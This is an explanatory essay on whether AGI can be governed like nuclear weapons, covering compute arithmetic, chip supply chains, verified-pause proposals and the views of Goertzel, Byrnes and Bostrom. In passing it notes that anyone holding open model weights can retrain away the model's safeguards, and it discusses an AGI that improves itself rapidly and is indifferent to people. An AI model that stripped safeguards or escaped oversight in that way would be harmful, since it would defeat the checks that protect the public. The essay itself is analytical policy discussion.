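# Is AGI a technology like nuclear weapons? Ordinary hardware, software and the limits of the comparison

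## What a nuclear weapon requires and what an AI system requires

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match or exceed people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, politicians, executives and scholars have often compared advanced AI with nuclear weapons and drawn on the history of the bomb for ideas about how to govern AI. The comparison mixes two independent claims: that AGI would be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that governments could control it as they have controlled nuclear weapons.

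People disagree about whether AGI can be controlled like nuclear weapons largely because they disagree about what is needed to build it. A nuclear weapon needs material that few states can make. According to one long-standing view, AGI needs only ordinary computers, programming skill and published science, so an inspector would have nothing to guard. Some opponents of that view answer that the most capable systems depend on specialised chips, much as a bomb depends on its material. Others think AI is more like electricity than any weapon.

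### From ore to weapon

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from a chain reaction, which only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain. The two that matter in practice are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium contains too little of the right isotope, so a state that wants a bomb has to increase that isotope's share at an industrial plant, a process called enrichment. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a state has to produce it in reactor fuel and then separate it out at a reprocessing plant. Engineers can build a weapon only once the state has enough of either material, and the weapon still needs a missile or an aircraft to carry it.

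International controls mainly track fissile material, because even a state with excellent physicists cannot build a bomb without it. Nobody keeps a register of people who understand fission. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Each state declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

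*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) credits much of this success to a sharp line between civil and military use. A power reactor can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries rest on that fact. The line is blurrier than the paper suggests. France reprocesses spent fuel for its civil programme, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations could go on to enrich it further. Inspectors therefore watch enrichment plants closely, but they at least have physical material to count.

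### From chips to model

Building a leading AI model requires chips, above all graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers wire many thousands of them together in data centres. Only a few firms can make the most advanced GPUs.

Training uses this calculation to produce a model. The developer begins with a very long list of random numbers, the model's weights. Software feeds the model text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of words. The developer then runs further rounds of training that reward good answers or successful solutions. The result is a file of weights. Inference means running the finished model by loading that file onto suitable hardware and giving the model an input.

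Researchers measure compute, the amount of calculation, in FLOP, meaning single arithmetic operations. A rule of thumb for language models of the simplest design shows why training needs so much more of it than a single use does. To process one token (a word or a piece of one), the model uses each weight for about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training has to do the same and then work backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which costs roughly another 4N. Over a training text of D tokens this gives:

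- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N × the number of tokens processed

Training a hypothetical model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, not counting the computation needed to read the question, so the developer could produce about 45 billion answers with the compute used for training. If the model reasons at length first and generates 50,000 tokens per answer, the same compute would produce about 900 million answers.

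That arithmetic is for one user or one copy, but inference for many users adds up to a lot of compute. If 100 million people each asked this model for ten short answers a day, inference would use as much compute in about 45 days as the whole of training did. A company that serves the world needs big data centres for both training and inference, but someone who wants a single working copy can do without one if somebody else has already trained the model and the weights are available.

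Nothing in the production of nuclear weapons is equivalent to copying a trained AI model. Each warhead needs its own fissile material, while another copy of a model needs the file and a machine with enough memory to hold it. Training also doesn't use up the chips, so the same data centre can train another model the next month. Klyman and Piliero conclude that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can prevent its spread.

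### Five ways to be like a nuclear weapon

Two technologies can therefore be similar at one stage of production but not at the next. The phrase "like nuclear weapons" obscures this, and it has at least five senses.

1. Destructive power: the technology could kill people or wreck societies on the scale of a nuclear war. Hiroshima and Nagasaki left no doubt about the bomb. For AI the claim is a forecast, and Klyman and Piliero, who do think that AI poses catastrophic risks, note that it has not yet caused mass deaths. The form of the harm is also in dispute. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's centre for international security, rejects the picture of a sudden strike and likens AI to a nuclear winter, in which damage cascades through global systems in ways that are hard to predict.

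2. Scarce inputs: nobody can make the thing without some ingredient that few can obtain. Klyman and Piliero, otherwise sceptical of the comparison, accept it here. Few actors have the compute to build advanced models, and they put the share of the United States and China at more than two-thirds of the world's supply.

3. Visibility to outsiders: other states can tell who is building it. Reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border in any number. A file of weights can cross one unnoticed. A large data centre lies somewhere in between, since outsiders can see the building but not what the chips inside it are computing.

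4. State ownership: governments develop the technology and keep it in their own hands. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* treats this as a major difference, because regulation is more straightforward when the developer is a state. In AI the developers are mostly companies. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

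5. A sharp threshold: there is a clear difference between having it and not having it. A state with one working nuclear weapon is in a different position from a state with none, and nine states have them. Whether AGI would arrive in this way is uncertain. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to the existing security landscape and to follow the path of earlier innovations that do not work by physical force. If she is right, there may be no day on which a country "gets" AGI.

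Only destructive power directly affects how dangerous a technology is. The other four mostly affect whether anyone can control it, and a technology can be dangerous without them. A lethal pathogen could kill enormous numbers of people, yet a laboratory that grows one needs no rare material and may look like any other laboratory from outside. Showing that AI could kill millions would therefore be a reason to want nuclear-style controls, but it would not show that such controls could work.

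### Who makes the comparison, and in which sense

The nuclear comparison is one of many analogies for AI; Klyman and Piliero mention a Cambridge list of 55. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* describes it as the dominant one, at least in American government and media. The people who use it do not all mean the same thing.

Klyman and Piliero quote Elon Musk as saying that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. His claim is only about destructive power, so it leaves open whether AI has any ingredient that a government could lock up.

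Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually models his proposals for AI regulation on nuclear institutions. Klyman and Piliero report that he has suggested an American agency for AI similar to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees power plants. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Altman and others at OpenAI also argue that AI's global impact is so great that it calls for an international regulator on the scale of the IAEA. Because such a regulator would rely on inspections, the proposal also assumes that AI development can be observed, and probably that it depends on scarce inputs.

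Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares the most powerful models with nuclear material, not with finished weapons. *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, by Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, paraphrases him as saying that AI may be nearing the point where it stops resembling cars and aeroplanes, which inspection and engineering standards can make safe enough, and starts resembling material that someone could turn into a weapon. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, carried in Russian translation by the news site Minval, has Amodei saying that today's strongest models already resemble such material. The more cautious version seems safer to rely on. Amodei has also called for government intervention to stop companies from deploying risky models, as War on the Rocks reports, but a power to block releases falls well short of state ownership. Daalder himself raises the question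 of ownership, noting that no private company may build, own or sell a nuclear weapon and asking why AI should be different if its makers believe what they say about it.

CIA director John Ratcliffe called the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" at a conference in Washington on 30 June 2026, according to his prepared text, which the CIA published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). On 12 June the US government had imposed an export control that forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two most powerful models, and it had only partly relaxed the control by the end of the month. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, an AFP report, took the remark as a tacit defence of that hard line. Ratcliffe himself talked about power, saying that the nation which best harnesses technology will determine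 the global future. He also promised to give his officers the best AI tools quickly, without waiting for a risk-free approach, which no one proposes to do with nuclear weapons. His comparison is about capability and national advantage, and the rest of his speech treats AI as equipment for everyday work.

Other speakers compare AGI to the project that built the bomb more than to the bomb itself. War on the Rocks reports that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first, and that in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Such a race makes most sense if AGI has a sharp threshold, so that whoever comes second doesn't get it. Bill Gates made a milder comparison in 2019 when, according to AI Frontiers, he called nuclear technology and AI both promising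 and dangerous. His description covers nuclear technology as a whole, including power stations.

### The scholarly literature

Academics have worked out the comparison in more detail than the executives have. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the nuclear case to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs, combining terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" with "artificial intelligence". She then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defines to include Cold War rivalry and deterrence theory as well as reactors and treaties.

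She sorts the works by the problem they address. Some study the years around the first bomb, when scientists and statesmen were beginning to think about control. Others cover strategy between rival powers. A third group considers which international institutions or agreements AI might need, often using the IAEA as a model or criticizing it. The newest group draws on the regulation of nuclear power, and often of aviation or finance, for ways to make AI safe within one country.

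Hatz's sample of 43 works excludes those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, those that make no recommendation for AI, and those that only propose extending existing agreements or law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. A short article that only says the comparison fails would probably not qualify. The sample therefore leans towards authors who found the nuclear case worth studying at length. Its size does not measure how many scholars think the comparison holds, nor does Hatz claim that it does. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, for example as a warning about policies that will not transfer.

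The likenesses and differences that these writers cite, as Hatz reports them, divide much as the five senses do. The likenesses concern the stakes: transformative potential, strategic importance, both peaceful and harmful uses, and above all the scale of possible harm. The differences mostly concern control. AI is intangible software, private companies lead its development, it changes very fast, and outsiders struggle to verify what anyone is doing with it. Writers who do see a likeness in control tend to find it in the chips, which they would govern much as governments now govern fissile material. Sastry and colleagues, who developed that idea in 2024, concede two limits to it in Hatz's summary: chips emit no radiation for a detector to pick up, and releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

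## The case that AGI needs only ordinary computers and public knowledge

Governing chips as governments now govern fissile material can only work if AGI needs a lot of chips. Some AI researchers have long doubted that it does. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- (a) A finished AGI could run on commodity hardware, meaning computers and graphics cards that anyone can buy in an ordinary shop.
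- (b) Somebody could also develop an AGI on such hardware.
- (c) Many people around the world have the necessary programming skill, and the mathematics and cognitive science are in print.
- (d) Governments therefore could not detect an AGI project, or deny it what it needs, as they can with a nuclear weapon.

Claim (a) does not entail (b), because an AGI that runs on a home computer may still have needed a data centre to make it. Language models already take far more computation to train than to run. Take the hypothetical model from the previous section, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Suppose a home machine has enough memory to hold it and a graphics card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. The card would take about 1.4 seconds to do the calculation for a 1,000-token answer, but about 2,000 years to train the model.

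Before the final training run, developers also have to find a method that works, usually through many failed runs. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts and learns most of what an adult knows in a couple of decades, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it. The brain is therefore some evidence that training an AGI could take few resources once people know how. It is weak evidence about the resources needed to find the method, because evolution, unlike researchers, searches blindly.

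If (b) is false, the argument still has some force, but only after someone has built an AGI. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI, points out that AGIs could be expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so they could spread quickly once they existed. Governments could then watch for the large project needed to build the first AGI, and would lose control only when somebody published or stole the weights.

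Even together, the three premises do not quite establish (d). They show that governments could not rely on guarding a scarce input to control AGI, but governments could still watch researchers, suppress their results or search people's computers. Anyone who concludes that AGI is beyond all control is also assuming that governments can't or won't do these things.

### Early versions

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wrote an early version of the Unix operating system, made a general form of the argument in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He was worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, including machines more intelligent than people. According to a news report carried by IATP, an American policy institute, he warned that individuals or small groups could cause disasters with these technologies without large facilities or rare raw materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them,"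 he wrote. He considered them a more serious concern than twentieth-century nuclear technology, according to Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*.

The Princeton article also quotes Joy's forecast that by 2030 industry could be mass-producing computers a million times more powerful than the desktop machines of 2000, which is what doubling every eighteen months would give. What counts as an ordinary computer therefore changes over time, and a project that needs a data centre in one decade might need only a desktop machine a few decades later. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a more extreme version of this possibility, called a hardware overhang. If hardware improves faster than the software for AGI, then by the time someone writes that software, enough cheap machines will already exist to run thousands or millions of copies.

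Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AGI (*Creating Friendly AI*, 2001; Yudkowsky 2008), had a different reason for thinking that a small project could succeed. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise his view, natural selection improved human intelligence by a process that itself hardly changed, and people cannot rewrite the algorithms in their own heads. A mind that could edit itself directly might also improve the process by which it improves, which writers on AGI call recursive self-improvement.

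This makes (b) much easier to believe, because the team only has to build a system good enough to take over the work, not a superhuman one, on its modest machines. In the scenario that Yudkowsky and others used to describe, a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in days, weeks or perhaps months, with very little compute. That is possible only if software alone can be improved that much. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that the argument requires powerful improvements that considerably raise the rate of further improvement. If most of the gains need more chips, the system will have to acquire them, and the project will no longer be small.

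Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, applied the argument to treaties, asking whether governments could ban AGI research. Ben Goertzel helped to popularise the term AGI, and he and Pitt were working on OpenCog, an AGI project whose code anyone could read and reuse. They considered the question separately before and after what they call an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and policymakers that human-level AGI is clearly within reach.

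Before that moment, they argue, a ban would have to separate AGI from the narrow AI that people already use and profit from, and nobody knows how to draw the line. At one workshop, a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress towards AGI and reached no definitive conclusions. Even with a clear line, enforcement would be hard. If a government banned AI-based trading, they ask, what would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing the approved statistical formula with machine-learning code?

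After the Sputnik moment, the benefits would be so obvious that some countries would go ahead while others negotiated, and diplomacy would be slower than the research. Goertzel and Pitt think there might be time to set up treaties like those for nuclear weapons, but only if progress stalled on some severe technical problem. Even then, they doubt the treaties would work as well. Nuclear development and testing have large physical effects that other countries can observe from a distance, whereas a country that broke an AGI ban would be much harder to catch. They also think a failed ban could be worse than none, because it would move the work from countries that keep their promises to countries that don't.

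Goertzel and Pitt concluded that monitoring AGI development would be "next to impossible". That was reasonable in 2012. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom later that year, was trained on two gaming graphics cards. The conclusion is less convincing for a system that needs thousands of chips in one place, since outsiders can at least see the building. Their observation about treaties holds up better than the one about detection, because inspectors can visit a data centre they can see, but finding it doesn't settle which calculations a ban should cover.

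People debating online also put the argument more bluntly, calling AGI a cheap Manhattan Project in a box. They imagined that a pariah state would put an AGI in charge of its nuclear weapons programme, in place of the experienced specialists it lacked, rather than send it into battle. AGI differs from the bomb in that it could design other weapons. But the state would still need uranium and somewhere to enrich it, so existing controls on nuclear material would still matter.

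### A small team with a new method

By 2025 the leading AI systems came from companies with enormous data centres, and the idea that a small team could build AGI had become unpopular. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, says most of his colleagues consider it somewhere between extraordinarily unlikely and already falsified, but he defends a version of it in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). He agrees that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, need vast amounts of compute, but he thinks they will never become AGI and that a different kind of AI will.

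Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts with no knowledge. The design of the whole brain has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people with that one design invented farming, science and rockets, which their ancestors had not needed on the savannah. He argues that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence therefore exists, and that nobody yet knows how it works.

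Byrnes then claims (b) outright. He guesses that one consumer gaming card could train a human-level AGI from scratch and run it. He says that the known relation between compute and performance applies to LLMs, and that there is no reason to expect it to hold for a very different algorithm. He bases the guess on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and leaves its defence to other writing.

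Byrnes also thinks it would take very little work to get from the first impressive system of this kind to one far better than people at nearly everything. An LLM gets most of its ability by imitating human text, so it becomes useful early but has a natural ceiling near what people already know. A brain-like system would be more like AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It would have to reach human level from scratch, but could then keep improving with little further effort. Byrnes estimates that the remaining research would take between zero and 30 person-years of work, over two years at most.

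If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train such a system once the method became known. A government that knew the location of every giant data centre and the code running in each would be only slightly better off. The people to watch would be researchers who experiment with toy models and publish the results freely, but Byrnes thinks regulation of them is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He adds that campaigns against LLMs may even help these researchers, who can present their own work as the safer alternative.

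The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable technologies, but he gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize, since a problem can stay unsolved for a long time and still have a short solution.

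Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* raised better objections. One pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, the standard architecture for LLMs, match it but don't substantially beat it, which suggests that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader answered that the whole current approach might have this bottleneck, which is what Byrnes thinks. A third asked why anyone should expect the discovery soon when neuroscience, an old field, hasn't made it. Another complained that the essay mixes fairly uncontroversial points with claims that rest only on Byrnes's intuition, such as that a small, little-watched group will suddenly reach the frontier.

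Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) argues that even an AGI from a new paradigm would very likely use neural networks, as the brain does, and probably deep learning too. It would then be fairly similar to today's systems, which might be a better guide to how much compute AGI would need than Byrnes allows.

Byrnes still held this view in February 2026. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he says that, if pressed, he would admit LLMs can do more than he had expected. He no longer predicts that they will plateau, and instead says that they will never match a human brain in some kinds of ability. His main example is building new concepts on other new concepts for years, which he thinks requires a system that keeps changing its weights as it learns.

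The cortex is a good reason to think that cheap training is possible, but a much weaker reason to think that a cheap AGI will arrive before an expensive one. If companies reach AGI first with LLMs and large data centres, whoever controls the data centres will have had some say over the technology, even if someone later finds a cheaper method. Byrnes accepts that he could be wrong about LLMs and expects the question to be settled quite soon.

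### Goertzel's case against a verified pause

In 2026 Goertzel returned to the argument in answer to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both published plans for a period in which AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI. Anthropic wanted to preserve the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would agree to stop under the same conditions, and each could verify that the others had stopped. The company compared this to arms-control agreements such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces treaty, but admitted that those took decades to build and that there isn't that much time now.

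Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, replies that the plan assumes, without saying so, that frontier capability comes from large, monitorable training runs on easily identified compute. Without that assumption, verification would be inconceivable, because inspectors would have no huge installation to watch, no clear threshold to enforce and no chokepoint to govern. The only remaining option would be a worldwide surveillance regime, which he calls fascist and suspects might not be feasible.

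He is equally critical of OpenAI's plan, which was for the United States to stay ahead and for defences to improve faster than means of attack. He argues that the capability reaches everyone else within months no matter who leads, and that anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to remove its defensive behaviour.

Goertzel then uses Hyperon, an AGI framework that he and colleagues have been building for some years, to show how the assumption might fail. Hyperon combines neural networks with probabilistic logic and a form of evolutionary learning that proposes and tests small programs, all working on one shared store of knowledge. LLMs learn by backpropagation, which passes error signals back through the entire network, so the chips have to exchange a great deal of data and usually sit close together. Hyperon's neural part is meant to learn mainly by methods such as predictive coding,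 in which each part of the network adjusts itself largely from local signals. Goertzel says that large networks of ordinary computers, or modest server farms, could therefore run it, and that the non-neural parts need even less computing power. The machines would be coordinated through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls.

Once AGI can run anywhere, he argues, keeping it closed is no longer an option, and the only choice left is between different kinds of openness. He names seven conditions, or "hinges", that decide how safe an AGI is:

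- whether it needs giant machines
- whether people can see what it is doing
- how suddenly it improves
- whether somebody can split off a private copy
- whether the larger network stays ahead of such a copy
- whether an early advantage helps attackers or defenders
- who is in charge

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train away its safeguards. Goertzel claims Hyperon would be less vulnerable to copying, because much of its intelligence would lie in the running network, with its constantly updated knowledge and many cooperating programs. A copy of the code would be a snapshot that soon became outdated. People could also read Hyperon's chains of reasoning, which they can't easily do with an LLM.

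Goertzel has a large stake in this argument, as he admits. He has worked towards this kind of AGI for decades, and he concludes that the safest course is to build the system he is building. The progress he reports on Hyperon so far is a long way from AGI. His team has infrastructure that can run all of its components on networks of powerful machines, and its OmegaClaw agents have shown what he describes as a remarkable ability to revise their own code. He is increasingly optimistic that the team will soon outperform the big companies' models in key practical ways. His essay gives no test results for these claims, and he writes that his team may or may not achieve AGI on Hyperon. His claim that the chokepoint has gone depends on Hyperon succeeding. Anthropic's assumption still describes how companies train the leading models today.

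Still, his objection to the pause does not depend on Hyperon in particular. A treaty that counts data centres would fail if any method could produce AGI without them. Hyperon and Byrnes's brain-like algorithm are two candidates, and the negotiators would also have to worry about methods that nobody had yet invented.

Byrnes's and Goertzel's versions of AGI would undermine the treaty in different ways, though. Byrnes expects AGI to need very little compute, so someone could hide a project in an office. Goertzel expects it to use ordinary machines, possibly a great many of them, and argues that the network becomes more capable as more people join. A public network of that size would be easy to notice but hard to shut down, because its machines would be in many countries and it would have no owner for governments to order to stop. Goertzel's version therefore better supports the claim that governments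 couldn't deny people AGI than the claim that they couldn't detect it.

He acknowledges the weakest points in his case. A state might rebuild enough of the network's advantage for itself. Rich participants might capture the network's governance, and he has plans to address this but no proven solution. A group with a private copy might need only a brief lead in one field. He imagines an AGI a tenth as intelligent as the shared one that is still good enough to help terrorists design a pathogen, which no defence, however quick, can recall once it is released.

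### Why the conclusion can alarm as well as reassure

Some people welcome the idea that nobody could restrict access to AGI. Goertzel and Pitt distrust elite groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, and point out that such groups are vulnerable to defection, subversion and force. If AGI needs only ordinary computers, no company or government can keep it to itself and use it to rule everyone else. But (d) is only a claim about control. Whether it is reassuring depends on how dangerous AGI is, and none of the premises covers that.

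The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the bad case with a thought experiment in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs fissile material, which only a large industrial effort can produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could instead have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He calls such bombs "easy nukes".

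Governments could try to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would probably make it again, and governments could hardly ban glass, metal and batteries. Even if almost nobody wants to destroy a city, a few people among billions do. Bostrom concludes that a world with easy nukes would face devastation unless it could stop nearly every attempt in advance, which would take far more intrusive policing and surveillance than people now accept.

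Simple arithmetic shows why the number of actors matters so much. Suppose each actor independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With n actors, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If each actor has an independent one in 10,000 chance of taking some action, the chance that at least one takes it is about 0.09% for nine actors, the number of states that now have nuclear weapons, and about 63% for 10,000 actors. The one in 10,000 figure is only an illustration, but the large difference comes from the number of actors alone.

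Bostrom's thought experiment is about physics, and AGI could be more or less dangerous than easy nukes. A bomb made from a battery is no use for defence, whereas AGI might help people find attackers, patch software and develop vaccines. Goertzel relies on this defensive use when he compares his network to an immune system. He concedes that it fails where attack is much easier than defence and the damage is permanent, with engineered biology as his main example.

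In Byrnes's scenario, however, catastrophe requires no malice. He thinks that by default a brain-like AGI would be indifferent to whether people live or die, because nobody yet knows how to give it good motives. A well-meaning researcher could then do as much harm as a terrorist. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that any solution has to ensure that most or nearly all AGIs are either safe or unable to do much damage. That standard is far harder to meet if tens of thousands of groups can build one.

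The low cost of AGI could also make rivalry between states worse. The race for the bomb was slow partly because each competitor had to build factories first. If an AGI project needed no factories, a rival could start immediately and in secret, and every government would have reason to assume that others had already started.

People who share the premises have recommended very different policies. Joy wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. Goertzel and Pitt recommended building AGI sooner, before better infrastructure let less scrupulous people build it by brute force. Byrnes would like AGI to come later, but he sees only one way to deliberately slow the last stage. A single group would have to gain a long lead, keep its algorithms very secret, and spend the lead on testing. He thinks this would realistically gain months at best. So he works on the motives such an AGI should have,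 and wants researchers to settle that question while the method still looks irrelevant.

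## The case that AGI depends on scarce chips, as the bomb depends on fissile material

Neither Byrnes's algorithm nor Goertzel's Hyperon has produced an AGI. The systems closest to AGI today are large models, which companies train in enormous data centres full of chips that only a few firms can make. If AGI comes out of the same process, it will depend on those chips, a physical input that governments could monitor and sometimes withhold.

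*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to set out this view in full. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, several universities and research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper names three technical inputs to AI (data, algorithms and compute), plus the skilled people who work on them. Once somebody publishes a dataset or an algorithm, others can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and nobody else can use a chip while one developer is using its full capacity.

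Control over chips is only worth having if chips largely determine what AI can do. The main evidence that they do is a set of regularities called scaling laws. As developers increase the compute C that they spend on training, along with the size of the model and the amount of data, the model's error in predicting text falls roughly as:

- error ≈ a × C^(−b), where a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data

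Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same proportion, so a developer who wants steady improvement has to keep multiplying its chips. Sastry and colleagues add that scaling laws predict this general error better than they predict particular abilities, some of which appear suddenly. Better algorithms also make the error fall faster as compute grows. Byrnes objects that the laws may not apply to a very different kind of algorithm.

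### How chips compare with enriched uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare the production of nuclear material with the production of AI models. A state mines uranium ore and enriches it to a level that suits either a reactor or a bomb. A manufacturer makes chips, and a developer uses them to train a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and an outsider could check either one at several stages.

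They admit that the match is inexact, because a chip is more like a centrifuge, the spinning machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. A data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, and a trained model to the enriched uranium. Models, unlike uranium, are easy to copy, so governments that control chips still need another way to control the models.

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because so few companies supply it. Uranium has these properties too, to different degrees.

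A leading data centre is probably easier to detect than an enrichment plant. Centrifuges for a small weapons programme can fit in an ordinary industrial building and use little electricity, whereas a big data centre can cover several football fields and needs a lot of power and cooling. Individual chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Inspectors can also narrow down what uranium is for by measuring how enriched a sample is, but a satellite photograph of a data centre reveals less about its purpose.

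Excludability is the degree to which others can be kept from obtaining an input. Whoever holds a chip or a stock of uranium can stop others from using it. But most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. Renting lets a foreign customer use chips that an export ban would stop it from buying. It also lets the cloud company cut that customer off at any moment, whereas a country cannot cut off access to uranium it has already exported.

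Chips and fissile material are both easy to measure. A regulator can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, much as an inspector can weigh uranium and test its enrichment. Physics also determines how much uranium a bomb needs, and the IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as the approximate amount that could make one. But nobody knows how much compute AGI would require, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability.

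Nuclear analysts combine a state's enrichment capacity with the amount it needs to estimate its "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could produce enough material for one weapon. The same sum works for a training run once somebody chooses a target. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told developers to report most training runs above 10²⁶ operations, more than anyone had used at the time. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, achieves 30% of its peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second. The number of chips needed is:

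- chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (2.97 × 10¹⁴ × seconds available)

About 21,000 H100s could finish the run in six months, and their servers would draw about 27 megawatts. With a gigawatt's worth of H100s, a developer could finish it in about five days. The calculation is as simple as the nuclear one, but a regulator can't be confident that 10²⁶ is the right target, or that it will still be right in two years.

The clearest advantage of controlling chips rather than nuclear goods is that chips have fewer suppliers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls, lists goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. According to Sastry and colleagues, each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in advanced chip production have only one supplier.

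### The supply chain

One such step is lithography, which prints the pattern of a circuit onto a disc of silicon, or wafer. Printing the finest patterns requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only the Dutch company ASML made them. Some analysts think manufacturers could produce high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently.

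ASML sells these machines to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which uses the same data. These shares cover all kinds of chips, including the simple ones in household appliances. TSMC's lead in advanced chips has been larger. In 2020 it did about 90% of foundry work on the most advanced generations, and Samsung did the rest.

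Demand for AI has become central to TSMC's business. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips and other products, made up 68% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

Sastry and colleagues, using figures from 2021 and 2023, put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at over 90%. That overstates Nvidia's hold on AI because it leaves out other kinds of chips, including those that Google and Amazon design and use on a large scale. But TSMC manufactures those chips as well as Nvidia's GPUs, so the factories would be a better chokepoint for a government than the chip designers.

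Other companies could eventually learn to do what ASML and TSMC do, and a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to help its own companies do so. Sastry and colleagues concede that export controls encourage China to build a supply chain without American involvement. They expect this to be extremely difficult, but if China succeeded, the United States and its allies would lose much of their power to withhold chips.

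### Data centres and spending in late 2026

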